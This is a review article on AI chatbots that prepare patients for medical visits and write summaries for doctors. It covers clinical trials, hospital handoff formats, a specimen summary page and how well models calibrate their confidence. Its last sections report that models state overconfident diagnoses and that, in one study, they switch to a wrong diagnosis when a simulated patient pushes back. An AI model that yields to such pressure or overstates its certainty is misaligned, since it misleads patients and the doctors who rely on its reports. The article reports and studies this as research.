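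*Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Powered Chatbot for Pre-CT Informed Consent* suggests that preparing the patient can save time by itself. Half of the trial's 86 patients used a chatbot that explained their CT scan before they talked with the doctor. Their talks took a median of 120 seconds, compared with 195 seconds for the other patients. This 75-second saving is about as large as PreA's, although the chatbot informed patients and did not write a report. But the main purpose of the doctor's talk was to explain the scan, so the chatbot had done part of the doctor's work. The doctors also scored higher for easing patients' worries, with 8.30 out of 10 compared with 6.46 for the chatbot.

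The Sichuan experiment by Chen and colleagues gives some reason to think that the report matters too. Their chatbot gave the doctor no report, and patients with access to the chatbot were less satisfied with the visit than other patients and found communication with the doctor less smooth. In the PreA trial, by contrast, patients' ratings of ease of communication rose from 3.44 to 3.99 out of 5.

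One explanation is that patients are annoyed when they have prepared carefully and the doctor starts over, which a report prevents. Another is that the Sichuan chatbot made patients doubt their doctors by warning them about medicines. The experiments also differed in visit length and in how researchers recruited patients, and few of the Sichuan patients answered the survey. A trial could settle this by having every patient use the same chatbot and showing the report to only half of the doctors, but nobody seems to have run one.

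### When the doctor does not read it

Doctors using PreA saw the report moments before the patient sat down. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), doctors instead received the material ahead of the visit, and many never read it. The study tested AMIE, an experimental Google chatbot that takes medical histories, at a large primary care practice in Boston from April to November 2025.

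One hundred patients with urgent appointments chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about the problem, summarised it so that the patient could correct any misunderstanding, and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the full transcript, a summary and the list of diagnoses. Two patients missed their appointments, leaving 98 for the analysis.

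The doctors returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits. In 16, they said they hadn't had a chance to look at the material before the appointment. Of the other 44 visits, they found it helpful in 33 (75%) and unhelpful in four. Doctors therefore reported that the material helped in about a third of all 98 visits. The true share is probably higher, because some of the doctors who didn't return a survey must have found the material useful. But doctors who had ignored it had less reason to fill one in.

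Part of the problem was delivery. AMIE had no connection to the clinic's record system, so research staff had to store each transcript securely and email it to the doctor. Some doctors complained that it arrived outside the time they set aside to prepare for appointments, so they had to review the same patient more than once. When the appointment was with a resident, a doctor still in training, the email went to the resident and not to the senior doctor who oversaw the plan. Better software could fix much of this within one clinic, but a patient who uses a consumer chatbot will usually have to send the summary as a message or bring it to the appointment. A message may go unread, while a summary brought on a phone reaches the doctor at the right moment but leaves very little time to read it.

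### From gathering facts to checking them

Brodeur and colleagues also interviewed the ten doctors who had seen the most patients in the study. These doctors said the visits had shifted from gathering information to verifying it. They compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student and said patients arrived with their thoughts in order, unlike patients who had searched their symptoms online and brought pieces of information that did not fit together or apply to them. In the surveys from doctors who had read the material, 57% said the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did during the visit.

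A doctor checking a history still has to go over the important facts with the patient. Asking "You stopped the tablets in March, is that right?" is quicker than asking about every medicine from scratch, but it works only if the summary states the fact clearly enough for the patient to confirm or deny it. The doctors' account is therefore a reason to write summaries as statements that a patient can confirm in a few words.

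The interviews are weak evidence that visits improved. The study had no comparison group, and the ten doctors had the most practice with the tool, which may have made them more favourable to it than their colleagues. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the work. Conditions were also much safer than when a person uses a chatbot alone, because a doctor watched every conversation by video link and spoke to the patient afterwards to correct any errors. In one conversation, AMIE described an operation the patient had already had as still to come. Patients needed a laptop or desktop computer and could have only one main complaint, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems.

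Two of the 114 patients who started a chat had to leave the study because they turned out to want to discuss a pregnancy-related or mental health concern, although the clinic's records gave another reason for the visit. In ordinary use, the doctor could have learned the real reason from a handover document before the appointment.

AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses was good by the study's own measure. For 88 of the 98 patients (90%), it included the diagnosis that reviewers took from the medical records eight weeks later, and AMIE's first choice matched that diagnosis for 55 (56%). However, 52 of the final diagnoses rested on a doctor's judgement without a confirming test, and the doctors had received AMIE's list before the visit. If the list influenced a doctor, it would have looked more accurate than it was. AMIE did slightly worse for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had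 confirmed, as one would expect if this happened, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The study also does not show whether the list improved the doctors' own diagnoses. Other physicians rated AMIE's and the doctors' diagnoses similar in quality, without knowing which were which, and found the doctors' plans for treatment and follow-up more practical and cost-effective. But the doctors had AMIE's material as well as the patient's records and a physical examination, so the comparison cannot show how well they would have done without AMIE.

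### When the expert already has the information

Specialists in the PreA trial had almost no information beforehand, so the report gave them new facts. An AI summary offers less when the doctor already has the records and only needs to find things in them faster. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* describes one such tool at a large American academic health system. Among 17 clinicians with complete data, the average time spent reviewing records fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit before the tool was introduced to 3 minutes 4 seconds afterwards. Eleven clinicians became faster and six slower. The difference was not statistically significant, even though the averages cover more than 16,000 visits, and other changes at the clinics could have caused it.

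Doctors may have all the data that patients collect themselves but no time to look through them. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) asked 16 health professionals specialising in heart disease and exercise to adjust exercise plans for invented patients, using a year of each patient's blood pressure, sleep and activity readings. The participants saw only charts for three patients, and both charts and AI-written summaries for another three.

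Fifteen of the 16 participants said that the summaries were valuable, but the measured benefits were small. On a standard questionnaire about mental workload, the average score was 24.5 with the summaries and 27.4 without them, a difference that could easily be chance. (The study's text gives the reduction as about 3.9 points, but the two averages differ by only 2.9.) Participants' confidence in their plans was nearly the same, at 4.38 out of 5 with the summaries and 4.27 without. A sample of 16 is too small to rule out a useful benefit. PreA, by contrast, saved time, but nearly half of its doctors did not feel that their workload was lighter. Opinions and measurements can differ in either direction, so a trial needs both.

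The summaries did change how people worked. Many participants read the summary first and then checked it against the charts, much as AMIE's doctors described their visits. One participant noticed that a summary mentioned a stage of high blood pressure when the patient's readings were not in that range, and could catch this because the charts were on the same screen. A doctor who receives only the summary from a patient would have to take a new reading or ask for the old ones. Another participant said they might skip the manual review altogether, even with the data at hand, if they could ask the AI questions.

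### Do patients and experts like the same things?

A company that makes a chatbot can easily ask users whether they are satisfied, but it rarely hears from the doctors who read the summaries. In the trial by Tan and colleagues, 802 American adults used either the structured or the plain version of a visit-preparation chatbot. The results suggest that feedback from users cannot replace feedback from doctors.

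On average, patients and clinicians both preferred the structured chatbot to the plain one. After the conversation, 73.8% of people who used the structured chatbot felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of those who used the plain one. Three primary care doctors reviewed a sample of 272 completed conversations and their summaries. They judged 67.2% of the structured conversations sufficiently complete at every step, compared with 50.6% of the plain ones.

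Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between patients' and clinicians' ratings of individual conversations, but they tested whether the correlation was stronger than 0.30, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both groups ranked the conversations in exactly the same order. A weak relationship could therefore exist. Still, the result gives a developer no good reason to assume that a conversation that pleased the patient would also satisfy a doctor.

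The three reviewers were also not the doctors the patients went on to see, and nobody asked those doctors for their views. The reviewers judged whether the chatbot had prepared the patient well, not whether its summary would help someone run the appointment. Users of the structured and plain versions were about equally likely to raise their prepared topics at the visit (71.7% and 69.2%), but so few people answered the follow-up survey that it could have missed a real difference.

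In the AMIE study, by contrast, physicians who read the conversations rated the chatbot's empathy and its handling of patients' concerns higher than the patients did. A physician can see from a transcript that the chatbot asked sensible questions and used kind words, but only the patient knows whether the conversation was comforting. Each group can better judge the text meant for it, which is another reason to test the advice with patients and the handover document with the doctors who receive it.

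### Do doctors get more diagnoses right?

None of these studies measured whether AI-written summaries helped doctors reach the correct diagnosis more often. In the PreA trial, the diagnoses in the reports agreed with the doctors' notes in 66.7% of the sampled cases. Disagreement was rare, ranging from 2.8% to 5.7% depending on the part of the report, and in the remaining cases the doctor had written nothing to compare. But the doctors had seen the reports before writing their notes, and agreement doesn't show that either was right. Basu points out that the trial did not count repeat visits or cases of harm, and wants future trials to record how often a report omits something important or includes unsupported information.

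Chen and colleagues came closest to measuring a later health outcome. Patients who had access to their chatbot were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the same hospital within two weeks. The estimate was only marginally significant, and some of those patients may have gone elsewhere or decided not to seek more care. The chatbot also sent nothing to the doctor, so the result provides little evidence about handover documents.

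Sorin and Klang (2026), in *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, propose a more basic test, which is whether the doctor ends up with the right problem. Researchers would ask patients separately what they wanted to discuss, then count how many of these concerns the AI's summary omitted or described wrongly. Doctors and patients often disagree about the main complaint even without AI. In a study of 6,722 emergency patients that Sorin and Klang cite, their descriptions differed in 32.6% of cases. The physicians were not necessarily wrong, since they may have put a more urgent problem first. A summary could list both the urgent symptom and what the patient came to ask about.

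Their review of earlier work also includes a small pilot that is closer to consumer use. In a children's emergency department, 31 patients or carers gave a history to ChatGPT-4 while they waited. Physicians who reviewed the summaries liked them but noticed missing details about previous visits. The summaries were not used in the children's care, so the pilot cannot show whether they would have helped. In *PCP-Bot* (Ananda Rao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), clinicians also rated a voice chatbot's summaries favourably, but the patients were simulated. Clinicians who review a summary without treating the patient can judge whether it is clear and well organised, but they cannot ask the patient about what it left out.

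Chitla, Cui and Li (2026), in *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics*, registered a trial in Chinese clinics that could show more directly what kind of document helps. In the first group, doctors receive an AI summary of the patient's complaint, history and earlier tests. In the second, the AI adds a diagnosis and a treatment plan. The third follows the clinic's usual procedure. The researchers plan to compare the doctors' diagnoses with an expert's and to record whether doctors use, edit or discard the AI's text. Unlike the doctors in PreA, these doctors can put the text directly into the patient's record.

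No results seem to have appeared yet, and the trial may be too small to show whether diagnostic accuracy improves. The planned sample is about 150 visits, or 50 in each group. If consultation times vary as much as they did in the PreA trial, this trial would have roughly a 70% chance of detecting a time saving as large as PreA's. It would probably not detect an increase in diagnostic accuracy from 80% to 90%, which would matter far more to patients than saving a minute of the doctor's time.

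## How should the document be ordered, and how long should it be?

Hospital handoff formats are a sensible starting point for deciding the document's order and length. Doctors and nurses use them at shift changes to pass patients to colleagues who did not see what happened that day. Hospitals have been standardising these handoffs for about two decades, and researchers have measured whether this reduces harm to patients. Trials of AI summaries have not yet measured their effect on patient harm.

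I-PASS, which Amy Starmer and her colleagues developed for junior doctors, has five elements. The outgoing doctor starts with illness severity. The patient summary comes next, and *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* divides it into a summary statement, the events that led to admission, the hospital stay so far, the current assessment and the plan. The action list gives the jobs still to do. Under situation awareness and contingency planning, the doctor says what might go wrong and what to do about it, preferably as an "if ... then" statement. Finally, in synthesis by the receiver, the incoming doctor repeats the main points so that the outgoing doctor can correct any misunderstanding.

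Nurses often use SBAR when they phone a doctor. A nurse might report that a patient's blood pressure has dropped (situation) and that the patient had surgery that morning (background), say that the cause may be internal bleeding (assessment), and ask the doctor to come at once (recommendation). Shahid and Thomas note in *Situation, Background, Assessment, Recommendation (SBAR) Communication Tool for Handoff in Health Care* that most hospital communication about patients is between nurses and physicians.

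The American physician Lawrence Weed devised the SOAP format for written medical records. The subjective section contains what the patient reports, including symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and allergies. The objective section contains what someone has measured or observed, such as temperature, examination findings and test results. The assessment gives the diagnosis or differential diagnosis, and the plan covers tests, treatment and follow-up.

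A reader with little time needs the urgent facts at the top, and doctors in the PreA trial spent an average of 15 seconds on a report. An I-PASS handoff starts with how sick the patient is, and an SBAR call starts with the problem. A SOAP note starts with the patient's story and gives the diagnosis in the third section, an order that suits a reader who has time to weigh the evidence before seeing someone else's opinion.

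### Do structured handoffs prevent errors?

The main evidence for I-PASS comes from *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014), a study of children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The researchers recorded errors for six months, spent the next six introducing I-PASS, and recorded errors for another six at the same time of year as before. Research nurses reviewed patients' records five days a week and collected reports from staff. Two physicians who did not know which period an incident came from then judged whether it was an error and whether it had harmed the patient.

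| Per 100 admissions | Before I-PASS | After I-PASS |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that did not result from an error | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Across 10,740 admissions, errors fell by 23%, or about one fewer for every 18 patients, and preventable harm fell by 30%. Harm not caused by errors barely changed, as one would expect if the improvement came from better communication rather than healthier patients. Errors in taking the history or examining the patient, the kind most relevant to a handover document, fell from 43 to none. Medication errors, the largest group, did not fall significantly. Handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

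The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the fall. Error rates dropped significantly at six of the nine hospitals, and at one they rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, though that rise could be chance. I-PASS also came with a two-hour workshop, role-playing, senior doctors who watched handoffs and gave feedback, and a publicity campaign with posters. The hospitals had no standard format beforehand, so the study compared having a format with having none. It didn't test different orders, so its results can't show how much the order of the five elements contributed.

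Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, extended the programme to 32 hospitals, including 12 community hospitals and many adult wards. Doctors in training reported 47% less harm from bad handoffs, and the share of written handoffs containing all the key elements rose from 10% to 74%. The harm figure is weaker evidence than the earlier one because it relies on doctors' memories of their own recent patients, and the doctors knew that their hospital had just introduced I-PASS. Several researchers hold shares in a company that sells I-PASS training, although statisticians with no link to the company analysed the data.

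Other studies have found better handoffs without better results for patients. In a randomised trial in six Argentine intensive care units for children, staff followed the format much more closely after training, but the rate of preventable harm was 60.4 per 1,000 days in hospital both before and after. The margin of error allowed for a fall of about a quarter. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handoffs and found that eight of nine elements had improved 18 months later, but readmissions did not change significantly. A modest benefit would have been hard to detect in either study, because intensive care units already watch their patients closely and many things besides handoffs determine whether a surgical patient is readmitted.

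The evidence for SBAR is weaker. In *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions*, McCarthy, Motala and colleagues (2025) reviewed a decade of research and rated the evidence that I-PASS reduces errors and harm as moderate in certainty, and the evidence for SBAR as low. In one German trial, intensive care doctors used a version of SBAR on a tablet during some periods and, for comparison, a tablet checklist about matters such as vaccination and insurance during others. Across 1,038 admissions, deaths, length of stay and returns to intensive care did not differ significantly. The doctors received only brief instructions, which suggests that a good template may achieve little without the training that accompanied I-PASS.

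A template can make some omissions more likely. AHRQ PSNet's *Meta-analyses of the effects of standardized handoff protocols* (2017) summarises a meta-analysis by Keebler and colleagues, which found that standard formats increased the amount of information staff passed on and improved patient outcomes. But some handoffs took longer, some omissions persisted, and staff sometimes passed on only what the format required. An AI system with a fixed list of headings could likewise leave out an important fact that fits none of them, so the document needs a place for such facts.

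### Which elements suit a document from a layperson?

McCarthy and colleagues define a handoff as transferring information "along with authority and responsibility". The outgoing doctor has examined the patient, and the incoming doctor can ask questions before taking over. When a patient brings in a chatbot summary, the patient has no clinical authority to pass on, and the chatbot has not done an examination.

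A referral letter from a family doctor to a specialist would be a closer model, because the specialist may never have met the patient and often has only the letter to go on. But McCarthy and colleagues considered only handoffs within a single hospital unit, so their ratings do not cover referral letters. AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, the US government report that includes their review, adds that most of the data come from teaching hospitals. The case for borrowing from I-PASS therefore depends on whether each element would still make sense if the sender and recipient were not colleagues.

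Illness severity should still come first, but the document can present it as a list of the urgent signs the patient reported and those the patient said were absent, leaving the rating to the doctor. When a doctor calls a patient unstable, a colleague can rely on the word because the doctor has seen the patient. A chatbot's rating would depend entirely on what the patient typed. The same reasoning applies to SBAR's recommendation. A nurse who asks a doctor to come at once is standing beside the patient, but a chatbot has only the patient's account, so its recommendation is a suggestion that the doctor can read after the facts.

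The patient summary carries over almost unchanged. The action list becomes shorter, since the doctor will decide most of what happens next, but it can still mention unfinished tasks, such as a blood test that another clinic ordered and the patient never had. Contingency plans belong mainly in the advice to the patient, who will be at home that night and needs to know which changes mean they should call for help.

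SOAP's objective section will often be nearly empty, because patients at home have few measurements. A blood pressure reading or a temperature can go there, with the date and the device used. If the patient has no measurements, the document should say so. In the 2014 study, an action list counted as complete if it said there was nothing to do, and a contingency plan counted if it said the doctor expected no problems.

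Synthesis by the receiver cannot carry over to a written document, because a page provides no way to check what its reader has understood. The nearest substitute is for the doctor to repeat the main points to the patient at the start of the visit, which can expose mistakes in the summary or in the doctor's reading of it. This works only if the patient is present and well enough to answer.

AI systems can keep to a format more easily than hospital staff can. McCarthy and colleagues describe a review of SBAR that found large improvements in how closely people followed it only in classrooms, and small to moderate ones on real wards. But a standard format helps most when the reader also knows it. AHRQ's *Tool: I-PASS* advises each hospital to choose one protocol and make it known to everyone, since standard scripts are easier to write and take in. A doctor who receives summaries from three chatbots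 gets little of that benefit unless the companies agree on an order.

### An AI note with the transcript beside it

Google researchers asked doctors what they wanted to see. Their paper, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), describes g-AMIE, a version of the AMIE chatbot that takes a patient's history but does not give the patient a diagnosis or personal medical advice. It passes its findings to a doctor, who decides what to tell the patient.

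The researchers interviewed ten outpatient doctors with 6 to 30 years of experience and had them sketch an ideal screen for reviewing such a case. The doctors preferred SOAP, and wanted to edit each section and see the original conversation. The finished screen has the main complaint across the top, the transcript on the left, the four SOAP sections in the middle and a draft message to the patient on the right. A doctor who doubts a line in the note can look for the patient's words without leaving the page.

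g-AMIE gathers the history, works out a provisional differential diagnosis and asks further questions to test it. Like AMIE in the Boston study, it then has the patient check a summary, which is close to I-PASS's read-back but at the patient's end. A separate part of the system writes the note in stages. It completes the subjective and objective sections, which summarise the conversation, before it drafts the assessment and plan, which require inference, and it writes the patient's message last.

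Actors played patients in 60 invented cases to test the system. Each case ran three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care doctor early in their career, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. These clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice and write the same kind of note. More experienced doctors then reviewed and edited the notes without knowing who had written them, and independent physicians rated both the original and edited versions.

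The raters found g-AMIE's unedited notes more readable, complete and accurate than those of either human group. They considered 80.0% of its records sufficient for later care, compared with 75.0% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the early-career doctors. The comparison probably understates what the human staff can do, because they had no training in this unusual task and doctors in particular are used to discussing a diagnosis as they go. According to the list of affiliations, all the researchers worked for Google or its parent company except one at Harvard Medical School.

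Two weaknesses in g-AMIE's notes matter for a handover document. The subjective section, which records what the patient said, scored lower for completeness and readability than the rest of the note, yet a doctor receiving a layperson's document needs that section most. Invented or misremembered details also appeared in about 12.5% of the notes, a rate similar to that of the human staff. In one case, the note left out pain in the upper right of the abdomen, a typical sign of an inflamed gallbladder. The note's argument that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely would have seemed reasonable to a doctor who read only that argument.

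### Why did the reviewers cut the notes?

g-AMIE's notes were considerably longer than the human ones, and doctors took slightly longer to review them. Reviewing a g-AMIE case still took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study, though that is a comparison between two experiments and not within one.

The reviewing doctors often shortened the notes, commonly by deleting the justification for the differential diagnosis. These deletions don't show that doctors don't want the reasoning, because they may have read it, found it useful and then removed it because the next reader would not need it. In interviews, they said reviewing and editing took significant effort. Their edits also served several audiences, including the patient, clinicians who would treat the patient later, and billing staff.

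Shorter notes were not clearly better. Vedadi and colleagues found no significant correlation between a note's length and its ratings. The independent physicians saw no clear gain in readability or accuracy after editing, and the edits did not reliably improve the diagnoses. Some of g-AMIE's extra length probably came from asking more questions. It covered 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners had listed for each case, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the human groups. Cutting the answers to those questions would save the reader time but lose information.

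A better solution is to put the material in layers. The first screen can hold what nearly every doctor needs, the next can hold the full history and the suggested explanations with their justification, and the transcript can come last. Readers can then decide how much to read, and they don't have to search the whole text for the few lines that matter, as they would with a long note.

Different audiences need separate texts rather than layers within one document. g-AMIE writes its patient message separately from the SOAP note. Reviewers accepted that message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases, and in 55% they saw no clinically important reason to change it.

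### What clinicians correct in AI summaries

Two studies from 2026 give more detail about what experts look for. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues, 2026) tested summaries of what cancer patients had entered in an app, including symptoms, medicines, weight, temperature and diary entries. Staff at Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, compared each summary with the patient's data. Most ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, but a few were poor.

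Reviewers gave the lowest overall scores to summaries they marked down for dosing errors, which received a 2, and to those they considered out of date, which received between 2.5 and 3. Missing information lowered scores less, because the rest of the summary was still usable. When the researchers looked into the dosing complaints, they found that the model had never received the medication data the reviewers expected. Reviewers complained about old data because the summary did not say what period it covered.

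A line or two on the page could have prevented much of the confusion, and neither problem was really a failure of summarising. A doctor who reads "Medicines: no list available" knows to ask, and one who reads "Entries from 3 to 17 March" knows how recent the symptoms are. The study is small, with responses from 19 people, and was written entirely by employees of the company that makes the app. Its results are most useful for finding faults, which the company had good reason to want to fix before launch.

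Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, compared summaries of medical research, not of patients. Ten specialists each wrote 200 to 300 words on a clinical question, and three AI models answered the same questions. The specialists then judged one another's summaries and the models' without knowing who wrote each one. They preferred the human summary in 26 of 50 comparisons and could identify it only 64% of the time.

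The best model, an older version of Anthropic's Sonnet, scored almost the same as the specialists for correctness (9.12 out of 10 compared with 9.14) and the same for conciseness (9.52). It scored lower for usefulness (7.34 compared with 8.14), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When the specialists explained how they had recognised the human summaries, they most often mentioned focus, and they also valued practical details such as drug doses. One summary can therefore be more useful than another that is just as short and accurate because its author chose better what to include, which a word limit alone will not teach an AI system to do.

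### A specimen first page

Adults read roughly 240 words a minute, so doctors could read about 60 words in the 15 seconds they spent on a PreA report. Sixty words is a reasonable limit for the part of a handover document that every doctor should see. The rest of the first page can be longer if clear labels let the doctor jump to the medicines or the dates.

The page below is an illustration. The patient is invented, and nobody has tested this layout in a trial.

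| Illustration | Invented patient |
|---|---|
| Reason for visit | Man, 61. Dry cough for 7 weeks, worse at night. |
| Patient's own question | "Do I need antibiotics?" |
| Urgent signs present | Has lost 4 kg since September without trying. |
| Urgent signs asked about, absent | Coughing up blood, breathlessness at rest, chest pain, fever. |
| Not asked | Smoking, dust or asbestos at work, drug allergies. |
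| Timeline | 4 August: started ramipril. Early September: weighed 82 kg. Mid-October: cough began. 20 November: tried a cough syrup, no effect. 1 December: weighed 78 kg. Both weights from home scales. |
| Medicines | Ramipril 5 mg once a day, read from the box. Atorvastatin 20 mg once a day, from memory. Patient says he takes no others. |
| Based on | One conversation on 2 December 2026. No medical records available. |
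| Next page | Full history, possible explanations, the advice the patient received, transcript. |

The first five rows come to about 55 words. A doctor who reads on will probably notice the ramipril, a blood pressure medicine that can cause a dry cough. But ramipril would not normally explain the weight loss, and the page shows that nobody has asked whether the patient smokes. The doctor can therefore start by asking about smoking, and has a reason not to settle too quickly on the medicine as the cause.

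The patient's question comes near the top because it may differ from what worries the doctor. This patient wants to know about antibiotics and might leave dissatisfied if the doctor discussed only his weight. His exact words also show the doctor what he expects to happen.

Every row should appear on every patient's page, even if the entry is only "none reported" or "not asked", so that doctors who have seen the layout a few times know where to look. There will usually be something to list as "not asked", since even g-AMIE missed about a third of the examiners' warning signs. A doctor would not want every missed question on the first page, so the AI has to pick the few that could change what happens next. An important fact that has no row, such as a recent trip abroad, can go under the reason for the visit.

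The patient's version might explain that a seven-week cough with weight loss needs an appointment within days, that he should keep taking the ramipril until the doctor has advised him, and that antibiotics may not help. It would also contain the contingency plan, in the "if ... then" form that I-PASS uses: if he coughs up blood or struggles to breathe while resting, he should get emergency help and not wait for the appointment.

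## How should uncertainty be stated so that the expert can use it?

The second page of the specimen document would list possible explanations for the patient's cough. The AI cannot be certain which is right, and the doctor needs to know why, because the source of the uncertainty determines what to do about it.

Sometimes a fact is missing, such as whether this patient smokes, and the doctor can ask for it. Sometimes the medical evidence is thin or experts disagree about it, so even a complete history would not settle the question, and the doctor has to read the studies or use judgement. Sometimes the facts and the evidence are good but the model handles them unreliably, so the doctor needs to work out the answer independently. The patient and the examples below are invented.

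| Source of the uncertainty | Vague wording | Wording the doctor can act on |
|---|---|---|
| A missing fact | "More information may be needed." | "Nobody has asked whether he smokes." |
| Thin or contested evidence | "Opinions differ." | "Two guidelines disagree on how soon to repeat a normal chest X-ray." |
| An unreliable model | "AI can make mistakes." | "The model ranked ramipril first in three of five attempts." |

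A single percentage combines uncertainty that more information could reduce with uncertainty that it could not. If the document gives "ramipril, 60%", the doctor cannot tell whether one more question would move the figure to 90% or whether nothing would. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) studies the first kind. It compares 27 ways of estimating a model's confidence in a diagnosis while varying how much the model knows about the patient. Its proposed method compares what the patient has reported with a profile of each disease's symptoms, so a gap in the history can affect the estimate. The tests cover only diagnosis, not written summaries, and trials with clinicians are still to come.

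### How researchers measure calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model makes 100 statements.

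| Stated confidence | Statements | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points |

The error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points, or 0.11. The model was overconfident at 90% and slightly underconfident at 60%, but the measure does not show the direction of each gap.

Good calibration alone is not much use to a doctor. This model was right 71 times out of 100. If it had attached "71%" to every statement, its calibration error would have been zero, but the doctor could not have told which statements to check first. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model in the table scores about 0.56, counting ties as half, so its two confidence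 levels would barely help a doctor decide which statements to check.

### Are current models well calibrated?

Some models' stated confidence is much more reliable than others'. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. In one set of 123 such answers, the average stated confidence was 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. A reader who trusted the stated confidence would have expected about two errors, but there were 21. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same clean material and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried, so overconfidence on this scale is not inevitable.

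Stated probabilities are less accurate on hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled only 10.3%. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), was 0.351. Lower scores are better, and saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The selection exaggerates the problem, because choosing conjectures with high estimates tends to pick out those whose estimates are too high. But a chatbot makes a similar selection when it lists its most confident diagnosis first.

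A model's confidence can also be fairly well calibrated even when its answers are often wrong. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found no model well calibrated overall, but three came fairly close, with average calibration errors of 0.12 or 0.13. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, was right only 41% of the time. Newer models are not always better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a Brier score of 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 0.367, which was worse than models from the previous generation. A patient's summary may come from a well calibrated model or a poorly calibrated one, so it should at least name the model that wrote it.

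Longer reasoning does not reliably make a model's stated confidence more accurate. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence models state before and after solving a problem. The later figure was often more accurate, but on logic problems Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error rose from 0.341 to 0.472, and its confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The medical evidence is less current but supports the same conclusion. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), models rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. Six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) rated their leading diagnosis 4 or 5 in at least 95.9% of conversations. On the exam-style cases, that diagnosis matched the correct answer only 29% to 55% of the time, though the matching was strict.

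The researchers also calculated the probability each model assigned internally to its leading diagnosis. The average stated rating was 4.6 for the fifth of diagnoses with the lowest internal probability and 4.9 for the fifth with the highest. The models had some information about their own uncertainty, but their ratings reflected very little of it. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) likewise found that two small models' stated confidence could not separate right from wrong answers to multi-step reasoning questions about medical images.

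### AMIE's confidence rose even when its first choice was wrong

The AMIE study in Boston provides a test with real patients. During each conversation, the chatbot kept a working list of diagnoses with a probability for each diagnosis. Neither the patients nor the doctors saw these figures, but Brodeur and colleagues analysed them turn by turn afterwards. They compared the 55 conversations in which AMIE's first choice was correct with the other 43.

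In both groups, AMIE's confidence in its first choice rose during the conversation, and its probabilities concentrated on fewer conditions. The final level of uncertainty did not differ significantly between the groups, but accuracy did. The successful conversations began with better lists, which improved as AMIE gathered more information, while the lists in the other conversations ended about as accurate as they began.

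The contrast is slightly weaker than it sounds, because in 33 of the 43 "unsuccessful" conversations the correct diagnosis was on AMIE's final list, but not in first place. The turn-by-turn accuracy scores also came from another Google model, not from doctors. Even so, when AMIE was wrong, more answers on average raised its confidence instead of helping it detect the error. The study therefore doesn't support printing AMIE's own probability beside its first choice, or treating a confident answer as more reliable because it followed twenty questions.

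Doctors' confidence can be unreliable too. Brodeur and colleagues cite research in which physicians' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy or to the difficulty of the case. So when a doctor feels sure after reading a confident summary, both signals are weak, and the summary's confidence may have caused the doctor's.

### When the patient says "Are you sure?"

The confidence in a printed answer may also depend on how the patient reacted to an earlier answer. Manoranjan and colleagues gave nine models 1,391 medical cases and had another AI model play the patient for three further turns, without ever adding a symptom. When the simulated patient argued for a wrong diagnosis, the models adopted it in 23.2% of conversations on average. When the simulated patient expressed doubt without naming an alternative, they changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0%.

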